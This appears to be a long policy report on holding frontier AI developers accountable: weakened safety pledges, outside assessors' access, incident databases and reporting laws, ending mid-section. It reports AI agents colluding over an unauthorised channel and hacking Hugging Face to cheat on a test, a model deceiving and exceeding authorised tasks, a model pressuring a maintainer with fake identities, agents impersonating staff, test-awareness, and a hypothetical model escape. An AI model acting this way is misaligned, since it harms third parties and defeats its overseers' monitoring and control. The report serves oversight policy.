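The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they all want companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

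These changes are hard to reconcile with the promise the four companies made in Seoul. As quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the promise makes no exception for competitors. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid openly breaking the promise by setting them high.

Anthropic's overall grade in the Index was C+ both before and after its decision, and the company stayed in first place. The experts objected to the decision, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the commitment. But the overall grade averages six areas, and Anthropic did relatively well in most of them. Its new framework also commits it to outside audits, which counted in its favor.

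Another weakness of scoring companies against their own promises is that a company cannot break a commitment it has deleted. California's SB 53, like consumer law, could make deletion more attractive because it penalizes large developers for violating their own frameworks.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the Future of Life Institute's summer Index. Among other things, the Institute criticized the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. In September, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

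*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

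The decision is better evidence than a line in a policy, because delaying a major model costs money. It shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release without a regulator's order. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its models had hacked another company in July, European officials were asking questions, and customers are unlikely to want a model that deceives them. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

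Scoring studies can easily miss a decision like this. The Index had stopped collecting evidence in June, and none of the 30 White House indicators covers whether a company has ever held back a model. Outsiders hear about such decisions only when a company or a journalist reveals them. Another developer may have quietly shelved a dangerous model and received no credit, or released one after its own tests went badly.

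### Promises about military use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of people inside the United States. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract.

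Anthropic dropped one promise in 2026 and gave up a government contract to keep others. Neither decision reliably predicts the next, and a single grade for "keeping promises" would hide the difference between them. A regulator would learn more from a list of each company's important commitments, with the date and reason for every change. Stelling and colleagues found that without such records, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

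### What companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score would not prove that a promise changed anything. All 16 companies in the White House study published descriptions of what their models can do, but those descriptions also help sell the models. Adobe earned a point for working with other companies on standards for labeling digital content, but it had founded its main initiative for that purpose in 2019, four years before it signed the commitments.

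Suppose Larkfield meets 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%, a year after making the same commitments. If it already met 12 when it made them, the commitments can explain at most the other four. Customers, competitors or new laws might explain some of those.

Research on the chemical industry's code could compare members with non-members and follow the same plants for years. The White House study had no scores from before the promises and no comparison group of companies that hadn't made them. Adding such a group would help, but companies that choose to sign may already be more careful, or more worried about their reputations, than those that don't.

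Researchers could do better with the September 2026 accord. They can still collect what the six companies published before signing and score it on the accord's terms, as a baseline for judging later reports. They could also score a few developers that stayed out, such as Amazon and Microsoft. This could show whether the signatories' public conduct changed more than the other developers' did, though it would not reveal what happens in private.

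## Reports by outside assessors and what access they had

Developers' published documents reveal little about what happens inside the company. An outside assessor may find out more, depending on whether the developer provides an ordinary account, an unreleased model, internal records or a desk in its offices. At Larkfield, the difference might look like this:

| Access | What an assessor could learn | What it would probably miss |
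|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | How often Heron helps with dangerous requests | Safety tests that Larkfield skipped |
| Early access to the model | What Heron can do before the public gets it | What earlier versions did inside the company |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether Larkfield's records support its safety claims | Records that nobody mentioned or handed over |
| Continuing access | Problems that arise during training and internal use | Anything outside the agreed limits |

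### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

- *Level 1* matches the best practice at the time. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about one system. It might conclude that Heron resists requests for help with weapons, assuming Larkfield was honest about which version it supplied.
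- *Level 2* gives the auditor more confidential information, so it depends less on the company's word. It also covers the company as a whole, and might conclude that Larkfield follows its own rules on security and on using Heron internally.
- *Level 3* would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked.
- *Level 4* would let the auditor rule out that Larkfield had deceived it about anything important.

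Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet technically and organizationally feasible. If they are right, auditors cannot yet guarantee that a developer isn't hiding something serious.

Because developers keep changing their models, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when any of those assumptions stops being true. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they also know from experience what developers refuse to show.

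### Testing without the developer's help

Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard is an example of outside assessment. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which they sorted into the Code of Practice's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Developers may have trained their models on public benchmarks, so answers to the original items do not count toward the score. The researchers rewrote each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated work conversation, with pressure to finish a task. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A model that looks safe on average may therefore fail when a user rephrases the request. However, a person checked a sample of the rewritten items and found that 17% no longer tested the same harm.

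Readers can also choose how much a model's abilities should count against it. If *s* is the model's safety score, *c* its capability score and *w* the weight on capability, the dashboard calculates:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Suppose Heron scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability. Its overall score is 80 if capability has no weight, about 57 if the two count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. Heron's answers are the same in all three cases, so anyone who quotes such a score should also give the weight.

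xAI came third of nine developers on the dashboard, although the Future of Life Institute's experts had given it an F. Its models may behave better than its paperwork suggests, or the benchmarks may miss what worried the experts. The dashboard can't settle this, because it contains no evidence about how xAI manages risk.

### Early access to a model

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. This is some of the best evidence that outside assessment makes a difference, since developers made the fixes before the public could use the models.

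Outsiders rarely see the terms that governments and developers agree on. According to Brundage and colleagues, when an assessment uses confidential information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

METR (2026) had more limited early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. It could use the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR would probably have had trouble finding any errors in the benchmark scores in ten business days.

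Testing only the finished model also starts too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some models also recognize when someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in tests than elsewhere. Apollo Research is not neutral, because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and has since become one, but its point about timing is correct.

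### Reading a company's risk reports

METR has also checked Anthropic's arguments about risk. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

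METR's later review of how Anthropic handles misalignment (a model acting against people's intentions) used only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but if the company had vetoed a harsher review, the public might never have heard of it.

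### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, AI could improve faster than anyone outside the company can assess it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. The METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR again took no money, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers bill for use of their models.

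METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators read test results for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. In their main measurement, scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

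Different methods of analysis put the pace of improvement at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This range matters to a regulator that takes a year to review a developer. During that year, models would improve by as much as they used to in about 13 months if the true figure is 1.1, or in nearly three years if it is 2.9.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AP (2026) summarized the result by saying that development was moving "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is fair but leaves out most of this uncertainty.

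Readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and a safety report should not speed up the whole industry. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

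The assurance levels don't capture this problem very well. METR had some of the access that level 2 requires, but it examined only one kind of risk. A reader of the public version has to trust METR's judgment, and so has much less assurance than METR had.

METR's access also let it compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

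METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made this criticism with the same confidence.

On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to observations of current models. METR may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have reached it independently.

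The main cases compare as follows:

| Assessment | Who chose the assessor | Who paid | Who could redact | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public dashboard | The researchers chose themselves | No developer, as far as is public | No developer | No known change to any model |
| British and American government tests | Governments and developers agreed | Taxpayers | Terms mostly not public | Developers fixed some problems before release |
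| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic and METR agreed | METR's donors | Anthropic could edit the text | No known change |
| METR's study of AI-accelerated research | Anthropic and METR agreed | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied tokens | Anthropic | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |

METR has also examined OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, in October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed some of the weaknesses.

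### Assessors inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto METR's risk analysis, but it can still require some redactions.

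Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the qualities the company looks for in evaluators, such as expertise in testing frontier models and owning no shares in the company they assess. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot that followed looked much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*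 (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.

Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not solely because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

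Suppose Larkfield used the same terms, and one of its engineers told an assessor over lunch that the company had skipped a safety test. The assessor could not publish this on the engineer's word alone. It could look for proof in the test logs, if it had access to them, or ask Larkfield to confirm it. If Larkfield refused, the assessor could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the report. Readers would then know that something was missing from the report, but not that Larkfield had skipped a test.

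Goodfire's role is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot as a whole falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

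### Can nonprofits verify developers?

METR's comparison of the two risk reports shows that a nonprofit can catch a misleading statement if the developer opens its records, but not that nonprofits can verify developers' claims in general.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that "verify" is the right word, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra argues that assessors should instead investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much evidence as they can. This would help competitors copy good safety practices and let outside scientists spot a weak or overly friendly assessor. Anthropic's redactions show how hard it is to publish the most useful evidence when it is also commercially valuable.

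A sound assessment requires more than access. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) identifies other conditions that are hard to meet. Assessors need tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to measure, some idea of how people will use or misuse the model, and some agreement about which risks matter and how they might arise. An assessor could read every file at Larkfield and still reach the wrong conclusion about Heron's hacking ability because the test was poor.

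Assessors also have few staff. METR lists about 25 technical employees, so a team of six at one developer is a large commitment, and it probably could not do the same at a dozen companies. Computing is another constraint. Emmerson and colleagues say the cost of running tests limited what their dashboard covers. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses significant amounts of their free tokens, and a developer could weaken such an assessor by ending its free use of the models.

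A company that cooperates voluntarily can stop partway through an assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, though this has not stopped it from publishing criticism so far.

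Developers and assessors also want to hire the same people. During the Anthropic study, one member of METR's team received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed the offer and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and assessors in either direction. But a long one could discourage experts from becoming assessors.

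Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about which assessors they admit. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An assessor's tests can also harm outsiders. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

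Researchers whom the developer did not invite keep control of their reports, but the developer can ban or sue them, and they have too little access to check most of what happens before a release.

### Making assessors less dependent

Pooled funding can make an assessor less dependent on any one funder. METR's supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled philanthropic funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But donors can lose interest, and they have their own opinions. A common fund that developers had to pay into would be steadier. It would work like the pool that paid the auditors in Gujarat, whereas California's SB 813 lets each developer pay its own verifier.

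METR would have needed a legal right to the data, rather than more money, to restore the check that Anthropic dropped. Illinois will give its auditors such a right, and the AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the Commission appointed METR to examine Heron, Larkfield could not choose a friendlier assessor, and it would risk a fine if it refused a lawful request. Officials would decide how much of the report to publish, though they would still have to protect trade secrets.

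Researchers who work without an invitation need protection instead. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors for good-faith research, which would cover only people who follow established best practices and would still leave victims someone to hold liable. A researcher who found a way around Heron's safeguards and reported it privately to Larkfield would probably qualify, while one who immediately published working instructions for an attack probably would not. Such a rule would let many more people test the models the public already uses, but it would not give anyone access to Larkfield's internal records.

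## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Researchers who cannot see a developer's internal records usually learn about a failure only after it has affected someone outside the company. Incident databases collect reports of these failures so that people can look for patterns. The best-known one, the AI Incident Database, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet kept by the researcher Sean McGregor. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, now runs it.

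### From a newspaper article to a database entry

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a hospital's booking assistant deleted appointments and that a patient missed treatment. The article mentions that the assistant runs on Larkfield's model, Heron. Anyone can submit the article through a form on the database's website, giving the link, title, author, date and full text.

An editor then decides whether the event belongs in the database. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that played an important part in it, and harm or near harm. The missed treatment counts, but an hour's outage of the booking page normally would not, because ordinary inconvenience is not enough.

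Editors judge the AI system's part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The event does not qualify if a clerk deleted the appointments by hand and the hospital used Heron only for other tasks.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. The editor could record a near harm if a nurse noticed the missing appointment and called the patient in time, but usually would not if the assistant detected its own mistake and restored the appointment.

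The editor also searches for an existing entry on the same event. If a national newspaper covers the story a week later, or the patient sues a year later, the editor adds the new article to the original entry. The entry for July's breach of Hugging Face, for example, has 12 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*.

The editor then writes a short description and names the developer, the organization using the system and the people harmed. The editor uses words such as "reportedly" for unproven claims. Editors summarize public sources but do not investigate the event themselves.

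Suppose the bank's assistant, which also runs on Heron, deletes notes on customers' accounts. Editors can record a new event as a variant of an earlier one if the same system caused similar harm for similar reasons. But if the bank has never said which model it uses, editors cannot link the two events, because Atherton and McGregor forbid them to guess who built a system. The database would then list the two failures separately, without showing that both came from Heron.

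### What the totals can show

The database had about 500 incidents in May 2023, according to *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023). By late 2026 its incident numbers had reached at least 1,836, though the number of separate incidents may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the number of reports attached to incidents in May 2026 as 6,173, or about four per incident.

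By Atherton's count, the editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. Each batch partly reflects what the editors chose to research, as Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup*, so the increase does not show that AI became more harmful. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases.

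Nobody seems to have published the share of incidents that involve general-purpose models, but the incident titles give a rough minimum. Of the first 122 incidents in the May to July batch, 20 (16%) have titles that name ChatGPT, GPT-4o, Claude, Copilot, Gemini or Grok. The true share is probably higher, because other entries involve invented court citations or scam messages that a general-purpose model may have written, even though their titles name no product.

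### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models instead of editors to select and classify events for its AI incident monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models also classify each article separately, and if the labels differ, the event gets the most common one. Another model looks for duplicates among the ten most similar events already in the monitor.

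In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,051 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It had grown by about 34 entries a day since mid-September, when it contained about 17,048. The OECD's description gives both 10 and 30 a day as the average, and the recent growth is closer to the higher figure.

Much of the difference between the two totals comes from what each collection counts. The monitor's hazards in November included United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and a US Federal Reserve survey in which investors called AI a risk to financial stability. Another was a military robot startup's failure to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a home. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude all three, because no AI system had harmed or nearly harmed anyone.

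The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to record later articles as separate events. If the patient sued the hospital a month after the missed treatment, the monitor might count the same failure twice. The OECD does not verify the entries.

Incident data drawn from media reports are better suited to studying media attention than harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts between them.

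Researchers at MIT are using language models to classify reports that the AI Incident Database's editors have already accepted. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compares eight models with expert reviewers. If the models do well, editors could spend more time finding incidents and less time labeling them.

### What public records miss

Both collections depend on someone making an event public. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent events that occur in wealthy countries, involve prominent companies or are reported in the English-language press, and to miss harm to marginalized groups, harm from routine administrative decisions and events inside private organizations.

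Failures during testing are especially easy to miss. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, was evaluating AI agents when they tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. The public knows about this because Epoch AI published an account. A small business might not have realized AI agents were responsible, and might not have written a report if it had.

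The databases also lack usage figures, which are needed to compare the safety of two models. Suppose editors have recorded 50 incidents involving Heron, a model with 100 million users, and five involving a competitor with one million users. Heron has ten times as many recorded incidents, but only 0.5 per million users, compared with the competitor's five. Even these rates could mislead, because journalists pay more attention to famous products and people may use the two models for very different tasks.

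### What developers must report

A legal duty to report can cover failures that never reach the press. As of July 2025, only China and the EU imposed such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
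|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Close to California's list |
| Deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other listed harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
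| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No regular publication | Anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly report by the new office |

Illinois also requires incident reports, as the American Enterprise Institute notes.

The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also asks developers for data on related near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident, so a developer that has had only near misses does not have to report them.

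### Serious failures that cause no listed harm

If Heron broke out of a test, copied itself to a rented server and ran there for an hour before an engineer found and deleted the copy, Larkfield would have lost control of a frontier model. But Larkfield might not have to tell the AI Office if the copy had damaged nothing and read nobody's personal data.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, so whether a failure must be reported can depend on luck. If Heron's copy had seriously damaged someone else's database during that hour, Larkfield would have had to report the escape.

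One could reply that the definition is broader than it looks, because it includes incidents that lead to a listed harm "directly or indirectly" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Seghir and van den Broek explain that the Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect link, for example when a model's output pushes a person toward a harmful decision. This widens the range of causes, but a harm must still occur, and the imaginary escape has no harmful effect to trace back to Heron. The draft itself, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), also deals with high-risk systems and not with the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

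The part of the definition about fundamental rights may cover more cases. If Heron had read customers' personal data on another company's server, that might have violated EU data protection law even if no customer suffered a loss. Many real break-ins would probably qualify on this ground, though an escape to an empty server would not.

The Code of Practice closes much of the remaining gap, but only for companies that have signed it, and some, such as Meta, have not. Its five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. If Larkfield had signed, it would have promised to report an escape like Heron's.

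The argument therefore holds for the Act itself. Disagreements about real cases make the gap more worrying, because a developer that wants to stay silent can use the uncertainty. Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, while Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company went further than the Act required in a report it filed. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis also judges that another OpenAI episode, involving a wiki, was not serious enough to count.

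California's law has a similar gap. It counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so Heron's escape would not qualify on that ground. But developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That rule requires no injury, so it could cover some warnings that the EU's definition misses.

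Legislators could close the gap by making certain events, such as a model escaping from its test environment or entering another organization's computers without permission, reportable whatever their consequences. Officials would receive more reports, many of them minor. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. Requiring only a short notice for harmless escapes, with a full report on request, would keep the work manageable for developers and officials.

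### Reports received so far

No regulator seems to have published how many reports it has received, so the public knows only about individual cases. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

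Outsiders also get some information through the Advisory Forum. Uuk reports that at the Forum's November meeting, the AI Office presented an overview of technological developments that included incidents. This lets some civil society groups ask questions, but the public cannot learn from it whether developers are obeying the reporting rule. Publishing the number of reports each quarter, with a general category for each, would reveal few trade secrets and would show when a long time had passed without any reports.

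### Who should collect, analyze and publish

Developers know the most about their own failures, but McGregor argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that fear of lawsuits discourages them from writing down what they know. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other cases pending. A frank account of what went wrong with Heron could help Larkfield's engineers prevent the next failure, but the patient's lawyer could also use it in court.

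McGregor suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might make products safer, but it could leave injured people with less evidence. That risk is a good reason not to let developers keep the only record of incidents.

The state should collect the mandatory reports, because only the state can punish a developer for hiding an incident. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and face less political resistance. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and prepare for federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. Beginning with security would cover model escapes but delay the reporting of many other harms. Eleven of the 148 incidents from May to July involved chatbots and self-harm, violence, delusions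 or similar dangers.

People who do not decide on fines should help analyze incident reports. A developer that expects its regulator to use every detail against it has a reason to write as little as the law permits. American aviation has a separate agency analyze pilots' reports for this reason. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that independent experts from universities and civil society receive key information and advise developers and governments. In the EU, members of the scientific panel could do this if the AI Office shared the reports with them.

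Nonprofits are well placed to publish incident reports. The AI Incident Database has a standard format and thousands of reports, but it would need regulators to send it information the press does not have. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that several organizations keep their own collections in a common format. Such a system could link a failure at a hospital to one at a bank if both had to identify the model they used.

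Some details, such as how Heron got past Larkfield's monitoring, need to stay secret at first, but other developers may have the same fault and need to know about it. Security researchers often handle this conflict by telling the software's maker first and publishing the flaw once a fix exists. A regulator could similarly warn other developers immediately and publish a short account a few months later, explaining what happened, how people discovered it and what the company changed.

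Whether that account should name the developer depends on how the regulator learned of the incident. People who report voluntarily may stop if they expect embarrassment, so they need more protection. Mandatory reports depend less on goodwill, and naming the company would let customers compare its conduct with its promises. Larkfield might then be tempted to hide an incident, so the fine for not reporting would have to exceed what it would lose from the bad publicity.

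Careful developers could benefit from open incident reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will get the blame for harm caused by the least responsible one. This happened to chemical companies after the Bhopal disaster.

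## Two incidents of 2026 and what each party did

Few incident records show who noticed a failure first, whom they told and who could demand an explanation. Two incidents in July 2026 are exceptions, because the organizations involved published long accounts. In one, OpenAI was testing its own models when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the other, Britain's AI Security Institute was testing an Anthropic model when the model acted against a real software project.

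### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test in which they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it gives its public models because it wanted to measure everything the agents could do.

Most of the dates up to August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

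| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes some faults and later resumes testing |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity on its own systems |
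| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack by cutting the agents off. OpenAI's alert came six days afterward and concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realize that they were its own.

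OpenAI could have acted sooner. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the May observations were. The company also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

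OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data. The agents did access five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

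European officials had little part in the early response. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but if Benifei is right, officials heard no sooner than the public. The office also could not yet fine anyone for withholding documents, because its enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

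### METR's six days at OpenAI

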